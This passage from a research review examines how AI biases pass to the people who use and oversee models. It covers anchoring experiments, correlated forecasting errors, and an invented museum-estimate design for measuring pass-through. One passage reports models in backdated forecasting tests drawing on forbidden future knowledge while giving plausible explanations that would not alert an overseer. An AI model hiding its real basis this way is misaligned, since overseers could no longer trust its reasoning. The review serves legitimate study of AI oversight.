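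The network amplified the bias because the human answers were noisy. If 53% of the labels are "sad" and the faces give no clue which ones, a program that must choose one answer will be right most often if it always chooses "sad". Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the network on random labels with the same slight majority of "sad", after which it classified every set as sad. When they trained it on accurate labels with the same majority, its bias was only 3 percentage points. The participants' answers fell between random and accurate, at 63% accuracy.

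Another 50 people then judged 300 sets of faces. Each time, they gave an initial answer, saw the network's and could then change theirs. The share of initial answers that were "more sad" was 50% before people saw any of the network's answers, 51% in the first block with the network and 61% in the last.

Other groups saw answers from people instead of the network, or saw answers with a false description of their source.

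| Answers shown | Description | "More sad" in the last block |
|---|---|---|
| Network's | AI | 61.4% |
| Network's | Another person | 55.3% |
| People's | AI | 54.6% |
| People's | Another person | No significant rise |

The network's stronger bias and people's belief that the answers came from an AI both seem to have contributed. People had reason to learn from the network because the researchers had told them it was trained for the task and had not given them the correct answers.

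This experiment shows that participants did more than copy the network's answers, but it did not test them without the AI. Participants knew that they were about to see the network's answer, so some may have tried to match it. The researchers also never trained a second network on the more biased human answers. They observed only one pass from people to AI to people, so the "snowball effect" they describe, in which small errors keep growing, is an extrapolation.

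In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went from left to right. One algorithm overestimated this by 25 percentage points on average. While people worked with it, their own estimates rose about 2 points from their starting level, a small effect (0.28 standard deviations). In a follow-up, 50 people used only this algorithm, for longer, and their estimates rose 5 points (0.72 standard deviations). People therefore took on about a twelfth of the algorithm's bias in the first experiment and a fifth in the follow-up.

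People also learned from an accurate algorithm, which reduced the average error of their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 points. They believed it had influenced them more than the biased one had, although the measured influence was about equal.

The third task did test people after exposure. One hundred participants repeatedly chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion. White men appeared in 85% of the pictures. Participants chose the White man 32% of the time beforehand and 38% afterwards, while a control group that saw abstract patterns went from 28% to 27%. The difference between these changes was significant (d = 0.46).

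It is uncertain whether the later choices were worse. Someone who thinks that White men are the largest of the six groups among financial managers, even if they make up just 30%, would expect to be right most often by choosing the White man every time. Glickman and Sharot argue from demographic data that the White man is not the correct answer, but that depends on the country. The second round also followed soon after the pictures, and Glickman and Sharot leave open whether any of the effects last.

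### Whether different models make the same errors

People could escape one model's bias by consulting another, unless both models err in the same way. In the first of his three studies, Spiro tested this by asking GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. He then calculated each forecast's signed error and found that the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. He concludes that the three models behave like a single oracle with some noise.

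The errors share the same outcomes, as in his third study, and that alone can produce a correlation of this size. For two forecasters without any skill whose forecasts vary independently and equally:

correlation of errors = outcome variance / (outcome variance + forecast variance)

If half of the events happen, the outcome variance is 0.25. If the forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their variance is 0.04, and the correlation is 0.25 / 0.29, or 0.86. With a standard deviation of 27 points, the correlation is 0.77, the same as Spiro's average.

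Spiro compares his figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. This comparison is fair only if the human figures came from the same calculation on similar questions, because two unskilled people answering his questions would also score about 0.86 by his method. He also estimates that three models are equivalent to only about 1.3 independent ones. By the usual formula, three unskilled forecasters with a correlation of 0.86 would be equivalent to 1.1 independent ones, although averaging their forecasts would remove two-thirds of the noise.

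A better test would correlate the forecasts themselves, separately for events that happened and events that did not. Unrelated forecasts would then have a correlation of zero. Models would probably still agree to some extent, as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro did when Chen and colleagues compared their stock market forecasts directly. But models might agree because they share a bias or because they use the same sound evidence, and telling these apart requires a standard for what the evidence justified.

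Spiro's signed errors are more informative. They show that all three models' probabilities were too high on average, GPT-4o's by 11.8 percentage points, Claude Sonnet's by 7.1 and Gemini's by 14.0. These errors are too large to be due to chance if the questions were largely independent. The models may share a preference for "yes", or they may have hedged and lacked information on questions that mostly resolved to "no". In either case, consulting a second one of these models would not have removed the error.

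### Whether models have moved Metaculus forecasts

In his second study, Spiro tested whether the models had influenced people's forecasts. He took 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and compared the community's last forecast before that month with its first after 1 February 2023. He then checked whether the forecasts had moved toward those of the three models.

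The community's forecasts had moved toward the models', with a correlation of 0.20. But this could happen without any influence, because forecasts tend to move toward the truth as news arrives, and a partly correct model's forecast lies in the same direction. After adjusting for movement toward the eventual outcome, Spiro found that the community had moved 2.3% of the way toward the models (95% interval −2.7% to 7.3%), which is compatible with either no influence or a modest one.

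The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as its estimate of 0.023. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would raise this to 80%, but his own standard error implies that it would take about 1,300. With his one-sided test, 80% power requires an effect about 2.49 times the standard error, so the standard error would have to fall from 0.025 to about 0.0092. Since the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, this would take 179 × (0.025 / 0.0092)² questions. With 500 questions, the power would be about 46%.

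The study has a timing problem that more questions would not solve. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did not exist in February 2023, so nobody could have consulted them. The study could detect influence only to the extent that the first version of ChatGPT gave forecasts similar to theirs and many forecasters had started using it within about two months of its release. It therefore provides almost no evidence about the influence of later models.

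### Ordinary users and skilled forecasters

Metaculus forecasters had little reason to defer to these models, since the community's Brier score on the 568 questions was 0.084 and the best model's was 0.161 (lower is better). The community forecast is a weighted median, which barely changes if only a few people copy a model. Spiro acknowledges that less expert users might be more susceptible to the models' errors.

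The experiments with online participants and students suggest that ordinary users can acquire an AI's error. It is therefore plausible that they would also acquire a language model's forecasting errors, but none of the experiments used a language model or asked people to forecast events. For professionals, there is a little evidence from real work. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions about kidney disease in children.

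Feedback may explain more of the difference between the laboratory results and those on Metaculus than skill does. Metaculus forecasters eventually learn what happened and receive a score, whereas participants in the experiments had almost no way to discover that the AI had taught them something false. An ordinary user who regularly sees outcomes might therefore unlearn a model's error that an expert who rarely sees them would keep.

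## An experiment that measures model and overseer together

Most of the experiments on overseers used AI errors that the researchers had written, and most of the experiments on models involved no overseers. To find out how much of a model's own bias reaches a person's final judgement, a researcher has to induce the bias in the model, then measure both that bias and the person's judgement.

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) came close to this. People made forecasts with the help of a language model, and in one condition the researchers told the model to neglect base rates and be overconfident while pretending to be objective. In one comparison, people with the biased assistant made more accurate forecasts than the others, mostly because fewer of their forecasts hit the limit at which the researchers capped extreme values. Accuracy is a poor measure of how much bias transferred from the model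 to people here, because an instruction to be overconfident pushes some forecasts up and others down by unknown amounts, whereas an anchor pushes every estimate in a known direction.

### The design

This design is an illustration, and all its results are invented. The questions ask how many thousand visitors each of 20 small museums had last year. The museums supply the figures before publishing them, so the researchers know the answers but neither the model nor the participants could have read them.

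The researchers first run the model 20 times on each question with a prompt saying that a random-number generator produced the number 150. They run it another 20 times with the number 50. They save all the answers and later show each participant one of them, drawn at random. Participants never see either number.

The researchers then randomly assign each participant to one of five groups. Everyone estimates the number of visitors to ten museums in the first block and to the other ten in the last block, when nobody has the AI.

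| Group | Number in the model's prompt | What participants do in the first block |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | – | Estimate without AI |
| Answer first, high | 150 | See the model's answer, then estimate |
| Answer first, low | 50 | See the model's answer, then estimate |
| Own estimate first, high | 150 | Estimate, see the model's answer, then give a final estimate |
| Own estimate first, low | 50 | Estimate, see the model's answer, then give a final estimate |

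Participants in a high group see only answers that the model gave after the high number. If they saw a mixture, they would have no consistent error to carry into the last block.

### Calculating pass-through

Pass-through is the gap between the final estimates of the high and low groups, divided by the gap between the model answers they saw:

pass-through = (people's average in the high group − people's average in the low group) / (model's average after the high number − model's average after the low number)

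Suppose the model's answers average 115 after the high number and 85 after the low one. The anchors are 100 apart and the model's average answers are 30 apart, so its anchoring index is 30 / 100, or 0.3. Participants who see these answers before making their own estimates average 106 and 94, a gap of 12, so pass-through is 12 / 30, or 0.4.

In the last block, the same two groups estimate the remaining museums without help and average 102 and 98. The gap of 4 measures persistence. A third of the error that people took from the model remains when they work without it.

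A pass-through of 0.4 does not show that people relied on the model too much. They had no way to know that a random number had influenced its answers, and how much they should rely on it depends on its accuracy compared with theirs. The group that works alone is there partly to measure people's own accuracy.

When people estimate first, researchers can also calculate the weight of advice. In the pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated tumour cell percentages with and without an AI's help. Across 560 cases, a regression gave the expert's independent estimate a weight of 0.55 in the final answer and the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44. Such a weight can overstate the AI's influence, because an expert who looks at an image again may correct a mistake unprompted, and an accurate AI's estimate will lie in the same direction as the correction. In the museum experiment, a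 second look would change the estimates of the high and low groups equally, so it would not affect the gap between them.

### Why randomising the anchor identifies the cause

People and models can make the same mistake independently. For example, both might underestimate how many people visit rural museums, because guidebooks seldom mention these museums. Their errors would then be correlated even if no participant had seen the model's answers.

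Random assignment removes this problem. The high and low groups judge the same museums and differ beforehand only by chance, so any mistaken beliefs about rural museums affect both averages equally. Participants never see the random number, so a gap between the groups that is too large to be due to chance must have come through the model's answers.

This reasoning fails if the number can reach participants in another way. Suppose the model gives a rationale with each answer, and in one it writes that the generator's 150 seems high for a museum of this size. Participants have now seen the 150, and it may anchor them directly. If that adds 5 to the gap, the total is 17 and pass-through appears to be 0.57, although the pass-through from the model's estimates is only 0.4.

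A rationale can pass the model's bias on to people even with the number deleted, because a model that has arrived at a high estimate may mention a museum's famous painting and leave out its short opening hours. The formula would wrongly attribute this effect to the estimate. The simplest remedy is to show only the estimate in the main experiment. Extra groups could also see a rationale, and the increase in the gap would show how much the rationale contributes.

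Asking for a rationale may also change the model's error. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered the anchoring score on all five anchoring questions, by 0.015 on average. With so few questions, the reduction was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). Researchers should therefore measure the model's gap separately for answers with and without a rationale.

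### How many people the experiment needs

A common target is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a gap of a given size if it exists. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of independent judgements needed in each group is:

judgements per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × standard deviation² / gap²

With a standard deviation of 40 and a gap of 12, this is 2 × 7.84 × 1,600 / 144, or about 175.

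Ten judgements from one person are not independent, since some people guess high throughout and others low. If the correlation between two judgements by the same person is 0.2, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.8. Each group then needs about 490 judgements, or 49 people judging ten museums each. All five groups need 245 people.

If each person saw five high answers and five low ones, that person's general tendency to guess high or low would cancel out. About 28 people could then replace the 98 in a pair of high and low groups, provided that everyone responds to the model in much the same way. But this version could not measure persistence.

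Forty-nine people per group are enough to detect a gap of 12 but not to measure it precisely. The 95% interval around such a gap would run from about 4 to 20, so pass-through could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.68. Other aims also need larger groups.

| Aim | People per group |
|---|---|
| Detect a gap of 12 | 49 |
| Measure pass-through to within 0.1 either way | About 380 |
| Detect a fall in pass-through from 0.4 to 0.2 when people estimate first | About 390 |
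| Detect a gap of 4 in the last block | About 440 |

Adding museums to the last block would not make persistence much easier to measure. Even with an unlimited number of museums, each group would need about 314 people, because people differ in how high they generally guess. It would be better to have everyone estimate ten museums alone at the start. If each person's tendency to guess high or low is stable, adjusting for it would cut the requirement from 440 people to about 215.

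All these figures assume that the random number shifts the model's answers by 30, but in Jhang's study the numbers barely shifted the answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. If the shift were only 3, a pass-through of 0.4 would produce a gap of 1.2 between the groups of people, and detecting that gap would take about 4,900 people per group.

Current models might be easier to anchor on unpublished museum figures, because they cannot know them. Attributing the number to a reliable source had a much larger effect on those two models, so researchers could also do that. Even if trusting that source is reasonable, researchers can still calculate pass-through, because the calculation requires only a random error of known size.

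### Adapting the design to recency and conservatism

To study recency, the researchers would randomise the order of the evidence instead of a number. Suppose the model reads eight undated reports about a building project, four favourable and four unfavourable, and gives the probability that the project will finish on time. The favourable reports come last in half of the runs and first in the other half. The order carries no information, so it should not affect the model's answer.

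Participants see all eight reports on one page, arranged independently of the order in which the model received them, so that their own order effects don't mix with the model's. If the model's estimate is 64% when the favourable reports come last and 52% when they come first, its gap is 12 percentage points. If overseers who see these estimates answer 59% and 56%, their gap is 3 points and pass-through is 0.25. The formula also works for models that give too much weight to early evidence, as those in Cheng and colleagues' simulated trials seemed to do, because both gaps would then normally be negative. A rationale that discusses the reports in the order the model received them could bias the results of this version.

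Measuring conservatism requires evidence of known strength, such as draws from Edwards's two bags of poker chips. For the random influence, the researchers need two prompts that contain the same evidence but lead the model to revise its belief by different amounts. The evidence must be the same because people who see different chips should reach different conclusions. One prompt might reveal the chips over twelve rounds and the other give only the totals, since Sobotka and colleagues found that models' updates shrank as a game went on.

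The correct probability that the bag is the mostly red one is 97% after a draw of eight red chips and four blue. Suppose the model makes only half the required change in log-odds when it sees the chips one at a time, and so answers 84%, but makes the full change and answers 97% when it sees the totals. Participants see the totals and one of these two answers. If those who see 84% make 0.4 of the required change and those who see 97% make 0.6 of it, they answer about 80% and 88%. Pass-through is the difference between the people's update slopes divided by the difference between the model's, or (0.6 − 0.4) / (1.0 − 0.5), which is again 0.4. Half of the draws should contain mostly blue chips, so that a general preference for red is not mistaken for a larger revision.

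Current models may be too good at such problems for this to work. In Jhang's study, all six configurations combined base rates with test results almost perfectly when the prompt gave the figures in a structured form. In a pilot that put similar problems into stories, GPT-4o mini's answers were off by 10.9 percentage points on average and Qwen3-8B's by 29.9. The pilot had only four problems per condition and used weaker models, but it suggests that presenting the evidence in ordinary prose may be a better test.

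### Questions the model can already answer

A model may have seen a published question and its answer in training. This would not create a false pass-through, because the random assignment still holds. It would shrink the model's gap, making transfer harder to detect, and make the AI look more useful than it is on new problems. New questions are the best remedy. Researchers should also ask the model these questions without an anchor beforehand and discard any it answers correctly too often.

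The problem is worse for forecasts. Researchers who do not want to wait for outcomes often use past events and tell the model to ignore everything that happened after a certain date. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) checked whether models can follow that instruction.

Their first test compares two prompts, one dated 15 May 2005 and the other 15 February 2030. Both contain the same figures for the American interest rate, economic growth and inflation, taken from May 2005, and a request for a forecast of the interest rate a year later. Both also include an instruction to use no knowledge of the world after May 2002 apart from those figures. A model that follows this instruction has only the figures and general economic principles to go on, so its forecasts should not depend on the date.

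The second test moves the knowledge limit forward to the real date, here May 2005, so the model may use its background knowledge of the economy at that time. Differences between the results for the real and fake dates can therefore come from either knowledge of the future or background knowledge that the model will lack when it makes real forecasts.

Eliseev and Seleznev ran both tests on three models from 2025: Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1. They used 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025 and collected 100 forecasts for each real date and 100 for its fake counterpart. All three models failed both tests for interest rates, inflation and growth. The differences were most noticeable around the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 and the pandemic of 2020. When forecasting inflation from August 2008, for example, Qwen3 Instruct referred to the sharp fall in oil prices in late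 2008 and early 2009.

Some leaks were less obvious. Given the figures for November 2008, DeepSeek-V3.1 often explained its pessimistic forecasts with plausible arguments that mentioned no later events. Given the same figures with a date in 2030, it gave more weight to the risk of rising inflation. An overseer who read only the 2008 explanations would have had little reason to suspect that the model was drawing on information it was not supposed to use.

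A failed test does not prove that a model used knowledge of the future, because the model may be responding to the date itself. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by setting the limit on knowledge close to the models' release and varying the forecast date up to 2035. In most cases, the forecasts changed much less than they had between real and fake dates. Qwen3 Instruct's growth forecasts varied with the season, but large differences remained when the fake date fell in the same month as the real one. A model may also have misread the instruction and taken the forecast date as the limit.

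Passing the tests also does not prove that a model is free of such knowledge, since that knowledge could affect both forecasts equally. Questions about events that have not yet happened avoid the problem. The researchers can calculate pass-through immediately, because the formula does not use the outcomes, but they have to wait to find out how accurate the forecasts were.

### Wording and model updates

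Small changes to a prompt can alter a model's apparent bias. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested anchoring with nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchors, three ways of presenting them, five questions and two rules for outliers. Together these make 2,430 versions of one experiment. The anchoring index was below zero in some versions and above 1 in others, so a researcher could have chosen versions to support almost any conclusion. These results do not show how strongly models anchor in general, and some of the variation may be noise.

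Vaccaro recommends preregistering the exact prompts, model versions and analysis, and disclosing how many prompts the researcher tried first. Horton and colleagues (2023) had questioned whether this helps when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap, fast experiments make it easier to keep trying until something works, and that readers won't see the earlier attempts in the final paper.

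In the joint experiment, researchers can reasonably test several prompts to find one that shifts the model's answers, since without a gap in those answers there is nothing to pass on to participants. But chance will tend to exaggerate the chosen prompt's gap in the pilot. If the pilot gap is 30, the answers participants later see differ by only 20, and participants' own judgements differ by 12, then dividing by the pilot gap gives a pass-through of 0.4 when the true ratio is 0.6. Researchers should therefore calculate pass-through from the answers participants actually saw. Because the prompt was chosen for producing a gap, that gap is also weak evidence of how biased the model is in ordinary use.

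Adding text to a prompt can change the answer, whatever the text contains. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) tested eight models with a biased user message, a neutral one or none before the main question. The presence effect is the difference in answers between a neutral message and none, and the content effect is the difference between a biased message and a neutral one. Suppose the model in the museum experiment averages 94 with no message, 100 when the generator produces a letter and 115 when it produces 150. Of the 21-point rise, 6 points come from the presence of a message and 15 from the number. Comparing the answers after 150 and after 50 excludes the presence effect, because the two prompts differ only in the number.

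A company can also update its model without changing the name, and even careful researchers may be unable to tell which system answered. In one of Jhang's follow-up experiments, requests to gpt-oss-120b switched automatically to a second provider when the first was too busy, and the log did not record which provider answered. In the main study, Gemini at high effort completed 3,049 of its test calls in one period and 653 in a later one. The schedule had not mixed the questions evenly between the periods, so a difference in results between the periods could reflect either the questions or a change in the model.

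Saving all the model's answers before recruiting anyone solves much of this problem, because participants then see answers from the same set whenever they take part. The researchers should run the high and low prompts in random order over the same few days, so that an update cannot affect one more than the other. They should also record the dates and the exact model version, as Vaccaro advises, because a later team may get different answers from a model with the same name.

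### Learning over repeated exposure

People's reliance on an AI may rise or fall as they get used to it, so pass-through on the first museum could differ from pass-through on the tenth. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that separate these changes. The table gives an invented example of how often people are correct on their twentieth decision.

| AI on the first 19 decisions | AI on the twentieth | Correct |
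|---|---|---|
| No | No | 70% |
| No | Yes | 78% |
| Yes | Yes | 73% |
| Yes | No | 66% |

The immediate effect is the change when people first get the AI, here +8 percentage points. The habituation effect is the change due to having used it before, here 73 − 78, or −5. These add up to the global effect, +3, which is the difference between people who always had the AI and people who never did. The skilling effect is the change that remains after the AI is taken away, here 66 − 70, or −4. A study that measured only the global effect would report a small benefit and miss that it had been larger at first.

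To estimate all four, Wang and Baiocchi propose a design they call a stepped double wedge, in which some people use the AI throughout, some never use it, and the rest start or stop using it at different, randomly chosen points. With 20 decisions there are 40 possible schedules, so the trial needs at least 40 people and in practice many more.

Randomly switching the AI on and off for each decision gives biased results when earlier use affects later decisions. Suppose previous use makes people up to 20 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI, which is right 75% of the time. People who have it for a random half of their decisions build up only half as much of this extra reliance as constant users. A long trial would then underestimate the AI's average benefit by about 5 percentage points, according to Wang and Baiocchi's formula. Their design avoids this bias but produces noisier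 estimates. In simulations with an effect of this size, it was more accurate overall than random switching only with about 175 people or more. When the effect was half as large, it needed about 833.

The last block of the museum experiment already measures a skilling effect. To measure habituation, the researchers could add a high group and a low group that work alone on the first nine museums and see the model's answer only for the tenth. If pass-through on the tenth museum were 0.3 in these groups and 0.4 in the groups that had used the AI throughout, habituation would have added 0.1. The researchers would have to randomise the order of the museums so that the tenth was no harder than the others.

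Wang and Baiocchi assume that the algorithm stays fixed and gives a single recommendation. A chatbot breaks both assumptions, because its answers depend on what the user asks and on the earlier conversation. The museum experiment satisfies both assumptions by using saved answers, so its results may not apply to people who can question the model.

### What would count against bias transfer

The clearest evidence against transfer would be a large gap in the model's answers and almost none in people's final estimates. A non-significant result is too weak to rule out transfer, and Jhang also warns about null results. With 49 people per group, even a gap of exactly 0 would be compatible with a pass-through of up to 0.28. Before collecting data, the researchers should state the largest pass-through they would consider negligible, such as 0.1, and conclude there is no meaningful transfer only if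 the whole interval lies between −0.1 and 0.1. That takes more than 380 people per group, because the interval will rarely be centred exactly on 0.

If the gap were 12 with the AI and zero in the last block, people would have followed the model's errors without acquiring them. This would be evidence against bias transfer in the strict sense, though the wrong estimates would still matter in any job where the AI is always available. Here too, the interval would have to be narrow enough to rule out a worrying gap.

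If the random number did not change the model's estimates, the experiment would provide no evidence about whether people acquire the model's error. Participants who estimate before seeing the model's answer have seen nothing from the model when they judge the first museum, so the high and low groups should differ there only by chance. A clear difference would suggest that the random assignment had failed or that the number had leaked. From the second museum on, a gap between the groups in these initial estimates could be evidence that people were acquiring the error.

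Two further checks would help interpret a positive result. The researchers could show extra groups the same model answers but describe them as random numbers. If these people's answers shifted just as far, the pass-through would reflect ordinary anchoring and not trust in the AI. The researchers could also repeat the last block a week later with new museums. If the gap had vanished by then, that would suggest that people had been influenced by numbers they had just seen, or had learned something they soon forgot.
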